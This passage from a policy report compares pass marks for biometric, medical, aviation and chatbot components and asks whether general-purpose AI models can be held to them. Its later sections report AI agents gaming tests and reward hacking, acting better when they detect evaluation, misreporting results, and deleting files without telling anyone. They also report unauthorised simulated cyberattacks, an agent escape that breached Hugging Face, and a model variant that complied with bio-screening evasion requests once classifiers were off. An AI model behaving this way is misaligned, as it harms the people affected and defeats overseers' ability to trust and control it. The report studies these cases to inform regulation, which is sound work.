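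One limit takes account of how people use the device. If an owner registers several fingers, a stranger has several chances to match one of them:

false accept rate with B fingers = 1 − (1 − false accept rate with one finger)^B

The result must not exceed 1 in 10,000. A supplier with a verified rate of 1 in 50,000 for one finger can therefore allow five fingers, while one with a rate of 1 in 25,000 can allow only two. Separate rules for the host device limit the number of attempts before it asks for a PIN, and testers switch that limit off when they test the component.

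The operating domain is fairly favourable, because participants are adults who have practised with the component and want to succeed, and the laboratory does not have to test every environment that might increase rejections. The alliance requires participants of mixed ages, genders and skin tones, but separate limits for these groups are optional. A supplier that opts for them must keep rejections below 6% in every group.

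The false accept rate covers only strangers who make no effort to deceive the matcher. The laboratory tests the component's resistance to fraud with 14 kinds of fake. The component has to meet the limit for each kind, so good results against most fakes cannot make up for a weakness against one.

### Face recognition tests without a pass mark

NIST's face recognition tests are much larger, but they have no pass mark. Developers submit software libraries that fit NIST's interface, and NIST runs them on its own images. The main collection contained 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people (NIST, 2020). NIST does not give developers these images for training or testing. The software is not allowed to adapt to the images during the test, according to NIST's answers to developers.

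The component NIST tests is narrower than the one in the FIDO certification because it excludes the camera. NIST can therefore test many products on the same photographs, but the results don't show how well a particular phone captures a face in poor light.

Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains the two main metrics. The false non-match rate is the share of image pairs of the same person that the software fails to match, and the false match rate is the share of image pairs of different people that it wrongly matches. NIST reports these rates and lets buyers judge them. Verihubs, a company in the industry, writes in its guide *NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks* that NIST "evaluates and reports, it does not certify".

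A single pass mark would suit few buyers. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 may be good enough when a phone compares a stranger's face with its owner's. But if the police compare a photograph with 12.3 million others at that rate, they get about 1,230 false matches. Each buyer can still turn NIST's results into a component-level standard by choosing a tolerable false match rate and the highest false non-match rate it will accept at that false match rate.

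The tests run continuously, and NIST lets a developer submit to the main tracks once every four months. A developer who updates a model must submit it again to get a current result. The waiting period also limits how often developers can resubmit in the hope of a lucky score or learn from their results. Participation is still high. In 2018, NIST tested 127 algorithms from 41 developers and then another 76, and it estimated that these developers made up a substantial majority of the industry. By comparison, eight of 25 invited vendors joined the London eye-screening study. New developers were still joining the NIST tests in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

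### Medical imaging software without the doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "standalone performance" for how well imaging software works without a clinician. Its guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities, such as lung nodules on a scan. The guidance is a detailed model for testing an ML component, though it is not binding.

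The FDA recommends that firms test on data that is separate from the development data and representative of the intended patients. Firms can obtain such data by including every eligible patient in order of arrival. They may add cases that are difficult for clinicians, but may not select cases according to how the software performs on them. They should report the share of abnormalities found and the number of false marks per case, with confidence intervals and separate results for important groups, such as small and large nodules.

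Before the test, the firm has to decide when a mark counts as correct. It could require a minimum intersection over union, as SMIRK's developers did, or require the centre of the mark to fall inside the abnormality. The FDA also recommends reporting how the results change with a stricter or looser rule, where that applies. This prevents a firm from hiding a weakness by reporting results only under the most favourable rule.

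Firms often want to use the same test data again because medical images with reliable labels are expensive. The FDA discourages this, since developers may deliberately or accidentally tune the software to the test set. If a firm still wants to reuse data, the FDA recommends several precautions:

- Draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how often each case may be used.
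- Keep developers away from the images and the results for individual cases.
- Record every use of the data, including who used it and what the summary results were.

The guidance sets no minimum sensitivity. Instead, the firm has to show that its software is as safe and effective as a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. This comparison avoids having to derive a number. The FDA recommends testing both devices on the same data if possible, which exposes both to the same difficult cases. But the standard is only as demanding as the predicate, so a firm that compares its software with a weak one has an easier target.

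For software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous, eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires both standalone results and evidence that doctors perform better with the software, but it sets no minimum for either. Requiring both makes sense when a doctor makes the final decision, because doctors may gain little from an accurate model, as the trial with GPT-4 showed.

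### The first autonomous eye test

When no clinician interprets the images, the software's accuracy affects the patient more directly. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. In 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The evidence came from a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*).

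Staff with no experience of photographing eyes operated the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers took more detailed images of the same patients, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's output. These grades were the ground truth. IDx, which developed the software, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and denied IDx access to it until the data were final.

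| | Target | Value that the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease detected) | 85% | Below 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it cleared) | 82.5% | Below 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The sensitivity target is less strict than it looks. The best estimate was 87.2%, but the confidence interval extends down to 81.8%. Statistically, the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75%, not that it was above 85%. With the same estimate, the trial would have needed about 890 people with the disease, rather than 198, to put the lower end of the interval above 85%. The FIDO Alliance requires the confidence limit itself to meet the target. Under that rule, a trial of this size might easily have failed a good product.

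Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the targets reflected both regulatory requirements and the expected number of participants, so the feasible size of the test influenced the pass mark here too. For comparison, they cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33% to 73% of cases.

The 87.2% also excludes 33 people whose photographs the software rejected as too poor to analyse, ten of whom had the disease. Whether these count as failures depends on what the clinic does next:

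| Treatment of people without a usable result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Sent home as if healthy | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |
| Referred to an eye specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

The first row gives the raw counts, which differ slightly from the adjusted figures in the trial's main results. The other two rows are calculated from those counts. If clinics sent home the people without a result, sensitivity would fall below the target. The product's warnings tell clinics to retest or refer them, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces. The software's effective sensitivity therefore depends on whether clinics follow that instruction.

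The trial also shows why test conditions matter. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to more detailed reference images, photographs by less experienced staff and a less selective group of patients. Despite the lower overall sensitivity, the software detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

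The 85% target applied only to this trial. The regulation for this type of software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires firms to measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions and give confidence intervals, but sets no minimum values. It also prohibits treating several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. Another retinal product had targets of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, according to Innolitics' copy of its FDA record, *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc*.

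The authorisation limits IDx-DR to images from one host camera model, the Topcon NW400. Its maker also had to agree with the FDA on which changes to the algorithm would require a new submission. In 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 after a test on the original trial's data, which gave a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, according to Innolitics' *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc*. Reusing the data was far cheaper than running another trial with 900 people, but it gives weaker evidence because, as the FDA explains in its radiology guidance, repeated use of a test set can tune software to it.

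Firms can now also ask the FDA to approve future updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe each intended change, how the firm will develop and test it, and what effects it may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the firm can make those changes without a new submission each time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the plan must include performance requirements. A retrained model is therefore still held to a standard, provided that the plan specifies a suitable test for each new version.

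### Aircraft equipment

Aviation authorities approved equipment separately from aircraft long before anyone proposed using neural networks in the cockpit. In the United States, a Technical Standard Order (TSO) sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment, and Europe has an equivalent system. TSO-C151, for example, covers equipment that warns pilots of terrain ahead. In level cruising flight, the equipment must warn them if the projected path would pass less than 700 feet above the ground. On a level approach to an airport, where aircraft have to fly lower, the threshold is 150 feet.

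The manufacturer tests the equipment, declares that it meets the standard and applies for authorisation. The authorisation covers only the equipment, and installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval. The manufacturer can make minor design changes under the existing authorisation, but a major change needs a new model number and a new application.

Guidance on machine learning does not set a comparable pass mark. A 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European regulator, covers learned models that assist people or work with them in a team. EASA asks applicants to choose performance metrics, calculate how much worse the model might do on new data than on its development data, and justify the resulting level of performance. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, which also set out what an applicant must demonstrate rather than one error rate for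 all models.

The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that focuses on how to develop and certify a learned component. This work could support a derivation like Pai's for the airport signs but would not supply the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. A Technical Standard Order (TSO) for sign detectors could contain that limit, along with assumptions about taxiing speed and braking.

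### The EU AI Act and international standards

The EU AI Act covers many sectors, including medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the developer, must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance.

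The Act therefore requires a threshold but does not set one. This is mostly management-based regulation, although the declared accuracy gives buyers and authorities something to check. If a provider declares 90% accuracy and delivers 80%, the shortfall is more obvious than if it had promised only "high accuracy". For many uses the provider assesses its own compliance, while others, including many medical devices, need an outside assessor. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment, much as in the FDA's change control plans.

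European standards bodies are writing standards to support these duties, including one on accuracy and robustness. Once the EU has formally listed a standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were late. Under that proposal, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A standard that covers both recruitment software and medical devices could hardly set one accuracy limit that is useful for both.

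International standards also lack pass marks. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, describes how to measure and compare the performance of models that sort inputs into classes. It can help two laboratories calculate the same metric in the same way, but it does not specify what score is good enough. ISO/IEC 25059, which Lewis and colleagues criticised for mixing component and system properties, contains no pass marks either.

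### The braking rule as a contrast

The US emergency braking rule shows that a regulator can set exact limits without examining the learned model. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, and it is also tested with pedestrian dummies. In the tests with a stopped vehicle, the car approaches at up to 80 km/h when the driver does not brake, and at up to 100 km/h when the driver brakes too weakly.

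Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can buy cars and test them. The deadline for complying with the rule is still September 2029, though NHTSA has proposed postponing it to September 2031. The rule applies to whole cars, so a detector supplier gets no certificate to show other carmakers.

### What the working cases share

| Scheme | What testers measure | Limit | Test data and tester | Updates |
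| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIDO Alliance certification | Sensor and matcher: false accepts, false rejects and accepted fakes | Fixed for each level, such as 0.01%, 5% and 7% | 25 or 245 people; accredited laboratory | Matching threshold fixed and learning from the user switched off during the test |
| NIST face recognition tests | Matching software: false matches and false non-matches | None | Millions of images that developers cannot see; NIST | New submission, at most every four months |
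| FDA guidance on radiology software | Marks on images: sensitivity and false marks per case | None; comparison with an older device | Separate patient images; the firm | Significant changes need a new submission |
| IDx-DR authorisation | Diagnosis from one type of camera: sensitivity and specificity | Trial targets of 85% and 82.5% | 900 people enrolled; clinics, with an outside reading centre | Agreed protocol decides when the FDA must review a change |
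| Aviation TSOs | Equipment functions, such as terrain warnings | Fixed for each type of equipment | Specified tests; the manufacturer | Major changes need a new authorisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy in the intended use | Chosen by the provider | Depends on the use; the provider, sometimes with an outside assessor | Substantial changes need a new assessment unless planned |
| US braking rule (host-level) | Whole car: contact with a vehicle or dummy | No contact at the test speeds | Track tests; the carmaker, with checks by NHTSA | Every new car must comply, whatever model it contains |

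The FIDO certification, the IDx-DR trial and the aviation standards each have a working pass mark for a component with a narrow task. In each case, testers can also get the correct answer without relying on the component. Laboratory staff know whose finger is on the sensor, specialists can examine better photographs of the retina, and a terrain map shows how high the ground is.

These standards also restrict the host or approve it separately. A matcher comes with installation rules, IDx-DR works with one camera, and terrain warning equipment needs a further approval for each type of installation. In the two cases with learned models, outsiders controlled the decisive test and the version under test stayed fixed. But the pass marks depended partly on how many people it was practical to test, a much weaker basis than a calculation of what the host system needs.

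## Can general-purpose models be held to such standards?

A fingerprint matcher has one task, so the FIDO Alliance could decide in advance which errors to count. But a single language model behind chatbots and AI agents may draft a letter, debug a program and answer a medical question. A pass mark for such a model is useful only if someone names the errors that matter and a score from one product holds at least roughly in another.

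### The argument from open-ended uses

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that performance standards will often work for general-purpose models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A performance standard addresses an identified problem, which the regulator has to specify in advance.
2. The regulator also needs a way to test or monitor whether firms comply.
3. People use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and different uses create different problems.
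4. The regulator therefore cannot specify every problem, so the standard will be incomplete.

In their example, a restaurant uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which seems harmless. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a wrong answer could kill someone. The model might also insult customers in freer conversation. A limit on wrong orders covers neither problem.

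Coglianese and Crum compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife, but they concede that some people use the knife only to open letters. If a legal research tool uses such a model only to check citations, the task is narrow and well defined, and a performance standard might work.

The citation checker does resemble the components that already have pass marks. Testers can look up whether a case exists in a court database, so they don't have to rely on the model for the right answer. They can also derive the limit from the host system. Suppose at most 1 in 10,000 citations filed in court may refer to an invented case. If the tool's users are lawyers who catch 95% of invented cases, the tool can invent at most 1 citation in 500. Coglianese and Crum point out that prisoners who represent themselves are much less likely to notice invented cases. If they catch only 20%, the limit falls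 to 1 in 8,000.

The argument shows that a standard for models with many uses will be incomplete, but it can still be useful. The US braking rule is worth having even though it doesn't cover most of the ways a car can hurt people. Coglianese and Crum go further and conclude that performance standards may be infeasible "in many if not most cases", partly because compliance is hard to test. They prefer management-based regulation.

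The third step also moves too quickly from uses to problems, because one problem can occur in many uses. Help with making a biological weapon is dangerous whether the model gives it in a chatbot, a coding tool or a restaurant's ordering system, so a regulator can identify that problem without listing the uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) nevertheless recommends regulating the applications and effects of general-purpose AI instead of the models, because the models are so adaptable. Whether that is right depends largely on how much a model's behaviour changes from one product to the next.

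### What counts as the component

A language model's weights are the numbers that training has set. They do nothing useful on their own. A model runs through prompts, tools, filters and control software, which engineers collectively call its harness. The table shows what these parts might be in the restaurant's assistant.

| Part | In the restaurant's assistant | Who usually chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
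| Weights | A general-purpose model | The AI company |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as the menu and a rule to be polite | The firm that builds the assistant |
| Tools | A program that sends orders to the kitchen | The firm that builds the assistant |
| Filters | Software that blocks certain questions or answers | Either or both |
| Settings | How long the model may reason and how much its wording may vary | The firm that builds the assistant, within the AI company's limits |

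The restaurant's model has a narrow task only if something in the harness keeps it to that task. Suppose a filter sends allergen questions to the staff but misses 2% of them, and the model answers 5% of those wrongly. One allergen question in 1,000 gets a wrong answer, compared with one in 20 without the filter. A standard for a confined model must therefore also test the confinement.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much can depend on the boundary between a model and its host system. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested several variants of an OpenAI model before its release in November. The variants shared a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) but had different safeguards. One benchmark contained requests for help with evading biological screening. The variants with all the safeguards of the finished product refused all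 of these requests. But when OpenAI switched off the classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

A test of the finished product alone would have passed the early variant and missed the model's weakness. That weakness mattered because the classifiers were the only effective protection, and anything that got past them would have reached a model that would comply. A test of the model alone would have wrongly suggested that customers could get this help. A standard that covers both needs two limits and must state which safeguards are on for each.

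### One model in different harnesses

Harnesses change ordinary scores too. In 2025, Princeton researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested two of Anthropic's models on CORE-Bench, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. They ran each model in their own harness, CORE-Agent, and in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
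| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5, the newer model, gained 36 percentage points from the change of harness, while the older model lost nine. A pass mark of 60% would have failed Opus 4.5 in one harness and passed it easily in the other. The nine-point differences are only four tasks each and could be chance, but the gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, large enough to see with only 45 tasks. The model and harness interact, as detectors and vehicles do.

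In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two later Anthropic models in a honeypot, a test environment with a planted temptation to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used one environment. If they hold up, tests for any standard could overstate how well a model behaves at work, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

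The harness can also include other agents. Srinivasan and colleagues' comparison of single agents with teams found that some models behaved much less safely in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating spreads, in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Cheating here means passing an automated check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat:

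- When a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.
- When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.
- The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' work. The cheating rate there was 70% for agents previously shown an accepted cheat and 32% for those previously shown an empty record.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a tenth of a firm's agents have a cheating neighbour, the overall cheating rate would be 0.1 × 44% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.2%. If half do, it would be 23%. Testers can weight a pedestrian detector's results for rainy nights by how often it rains. They can't look up the share of agents with a cheating neighbour, because it depends on how much the agents cheat.

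### Is safety a property of the model?

In a 2024 essay that predates most of these experiments, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI safety depends on context and so is not a property of a model. They compared a model that nobody can misuse to a computer "that can't be used for bad things" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

Their main reason is that the model often lacks the information needed to tell whether a use is harmful. Someone who asks for a polite email reminding customers to update their payment details may work for a shop or may be planning a fraud. The text can be the same in both cases, and the danger comes from the link the sender adds afterwards. No limit on the model's outputs can distinguish the two cases, but an email provider that checks links may be able to.

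*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, accepts many of their points but rejects the blanket conclusion, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a similar division in research. Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, while researchers working on the most advanced models study questions that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

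The reply is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If a model can break into a well-defended network in one harness, it has that ability, and someone else could build a similar harness. The relevant quantity is the best result over all harnesses:

capability of the model = highest score it can reach in any harness

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this idea. AISI built a simulated company network without deliberately adding a route into it, and tested whether OpenAI's models could find one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded. AISI had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to test capability, but it states that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

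However, such a test can only show that a model exceeds a limit. A tester who had tried Opus 4.5 only in CORE-Agent would have measured its ability at 42%, although it could reach at least 78%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that careful prompting, further training and added tools can significantly change a general-purpose model's capabilities. A rule that no harness may give a model some dangerous ability is clear enough for a tester to reject a model, but no finite set of tests can prove that a model complies.

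Testing a tendency means measuring how often a model does something, rather than whether it can. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports such a test. AISI asked models to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether they attacked targets outside it, for example through software on which the target depends. Another language model simulated the whole scenario, so nothing real was at risk, and the classifiers that would have blocked such attacks were off. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

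All three models faced the same kind of scenario, so the difference must come largely from the models. But the simulated exercise is itself a host, and the rates might be quite different in another. In peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 with or without the extra sentence, but the size of the gap changed. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a rate of misbehaviour has no meaning without a context. The reply is also right that testers can hold the context fixed and compare models, as long as the standard names the contexts it covers. Neither kind of test can cover misuse that depends on facts hidden from the model, such as the fraudster's link.

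### Cheating rates and the missing pass mark

The broadest public comparison of how models tend to behave is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan averages the share of runs in which agents cheat over 25 scenarios and keeps the test items private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. The table shows some of the results for 20 models.

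| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom are far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also pays for these public tests itself, although Faisal notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker has a metric, a fixed set of tasks and an outside tester, so it lacks only a threshold. A regulator could set one at 5%, for example.

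Opus 5.5 would pass if judged by its estimate of 4.1%, but the confidence interval that Faisal reports runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as an interval from 140 independent runs. If the upper end had to be below 5%, as under the FIDO Alliance's approach, Opus 5.5 would fail.

The average could also hide a serious fault. A model that never cheated in 24 scenarios and always cheated in the 25th would score 4% and pass. A limit for each scenario would prevent this, but five runs are too few to check it. Even if a model never cheats in five runs, its true rate could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a cheat, or 1,475 for all 25 scenarios.

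A different set of tasks can reverse the result. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Both models would pass the 5% limit on Gray Swan's tasks and fail it on peralice's, and only peralice's benchmark shows a difference between them.

Cheating is also hard to count, because someone has to decide what the agent was allowed to do. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to check the record of each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". People can miss cheating too. At first, peralice took some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grader errors, but found on closer inspection that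 the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this problem by planting the shortcuts. It adapts a well-known set of programming tasks so that each contains an opportunity to cheat, and a program can reliably detect when a model takes it. This gives testers ground truth, much as SMIRK's simulator recorded where it had placed each pedestrian. However, the automatic count covers only the planted shortcuts, and a model might treat those differently from the ones it finds on its own.

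Even a perfectly measured rate of 5% would not be the rate at which customers encounter cheating, since most real tasks may offer no tempting shortcut. The host determines how often the temptation arises and what happens next:

harmful cheats per task = share of tasks with a shortcut × cheating rate × share of cheats that the host fails to stop

If one task in 100 offers a shortcut and the host stops nothing, a model that cheats on 0.8% of those tasks does so 8 times in 100,000 tasks, and one that cheats on 62.8% does so 628 times. Dang reports in *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* that one fixed rule on tool use, enforced outside the model, cut successful cheats by about 79%, which would reduce the 628 to about 132. The figure is only a rough guide, because the experiment told five models to cheat and a security company published it. But it shows why a regulator can't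 derive a limit on the cheating rate without assumptions about the host. A firm whose agents can delete other teams' files needs a much lower rate than one whose agents can only suggest deletions.

### Release standards at OpenAI

AI companies already decide whether a model is good enough to release, so they must have some standard. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026) adds in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks,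 which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI gave up a release because of how the model behaved in tests, before any customer had built a product on it. This is strong evidence that testing a model can have consequences.

The public knows more about the tests than about the standard a model must meet to pass them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that month for an earlier model, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, declines to exploit a planted weakness in a security exercise, and deceives users about its code or a broken search tool. Another test forecasts misbehaviour by simulating OpenAI's internal coding traffic, which is closer to actual use. The card also covers evaluations by two outside organisations, AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) follows the same practice for the model released in November.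 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, describes alignment tests both when the company's own staff start to use a model and before public release.

OpenAI explained its decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra by comparing the model with its predecessor. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

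Like the FDA's comparison with an older device, comparing a new model with its predecessor avoids deriving a number, but the standard is only as demanding as the predecessor's performance. It also requires a margin, because a new model that is exactly as good as the old one will do worse on any one test about half the time by chance. With ten independent tests, a company that tolerated no decline on any test would reject an equally good model 99.9% of the time. Outsiders can't judge how strict the standard is unless they know how large a decline the company accepts.

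OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes in words its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, at levels called "High" and "Critical". In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. Testers can look for this outcome, but they must decide how many systems count as "many". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet this threshold.

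The threshold may also change. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had added monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing. A standard gives outsiders little assurance if the tested company can rewrite it while a model is close to the limit, though the company may have good reasons to revise its limits as it learns.

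OpenAI has since called for limits that all developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

### Grades for chatbots

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes fixed grades. Version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests a chatbot with about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Other language models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the grade depends on how many answers do.

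| Grade | Answers that break the rules |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

AILuminate answers part of Coglianese and Crum's argument. It measures 12 problems that can arise in many uses of a chatbot, rather than trying to list every use. A buyer can use any grade as a pass mark.

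Only the top grade has an absolute limit, though. The reference for the others comes from openly available models, so those grades measure how a chatbot compares with these models, not how much harm it might do. A chatbot that broke the rules in 2.5% of answers would be "good" against a reference that broke them in 2%, but only "fair" if MLCommons later adopted a better reference at 1%. The test also uses only single prompts and written answers, so a chatbot could earn a high grade and still cheat or delete files once someone gives it tools.

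### What the law requires

The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as separate from the systems that firms build on it, so it allows tests of the model itself. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and require access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

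None of these rules sets a pass mark for behaviour. The best-known number in them is 10²⁵, the number of calculations in training above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Above that level, the developer must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks. Under a voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025, developers should define measurable levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so each developer still chooses its own limits. They should also test the model with tools and harnesses like those in its expected use, so that the results account for the harness's effect.

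California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, but it lets the developers choose the thresholds.

China comes closest to a numerical limit on behaviour. Its basic security requirements for generative AI services, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, support the registration that public services need. They list 31 risks, from discrimination to inciting the overthrow of the state, and set these limits:

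- At least 90% of answers must be acceptable in a sample of at least 1,000 test questions.
- The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it ought to answer.

The last two limits work well together, because a service could meet one by refusing every question and the other by refusing none. Chinese regulators have named the problems in advance, as the first step of Coglianese and Crum's argument requires, and their list reflects the government's political aims as well as safety. The limits apply to the sample result with no allowance for chance, so a service whose true refusal rate for forbidden questions is exactly 95% passes more than half the time. They also apply to the service with its filters, so a provider can meet them by adding a stricter filter without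 changing the model. The questions test only what the service writes, so an agent's score would not fall if it deleted another team's files.

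## When do component-level standards work, and what are the alternatives?

China's regulators could set limits for chatbots because they had already listed the risks they wanted to control. Coglianese doubts that regulators will often be able to do the same for learned models. Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, reasons as follows:

1. A performance standard requires the regulator to specify the desired outcome clearly enough to monitor it.
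2. The regulator must then have the capacity to do the monitoring.
3. Both may be possible when the model is part of a larger system that people can observe independently, test and monitor.
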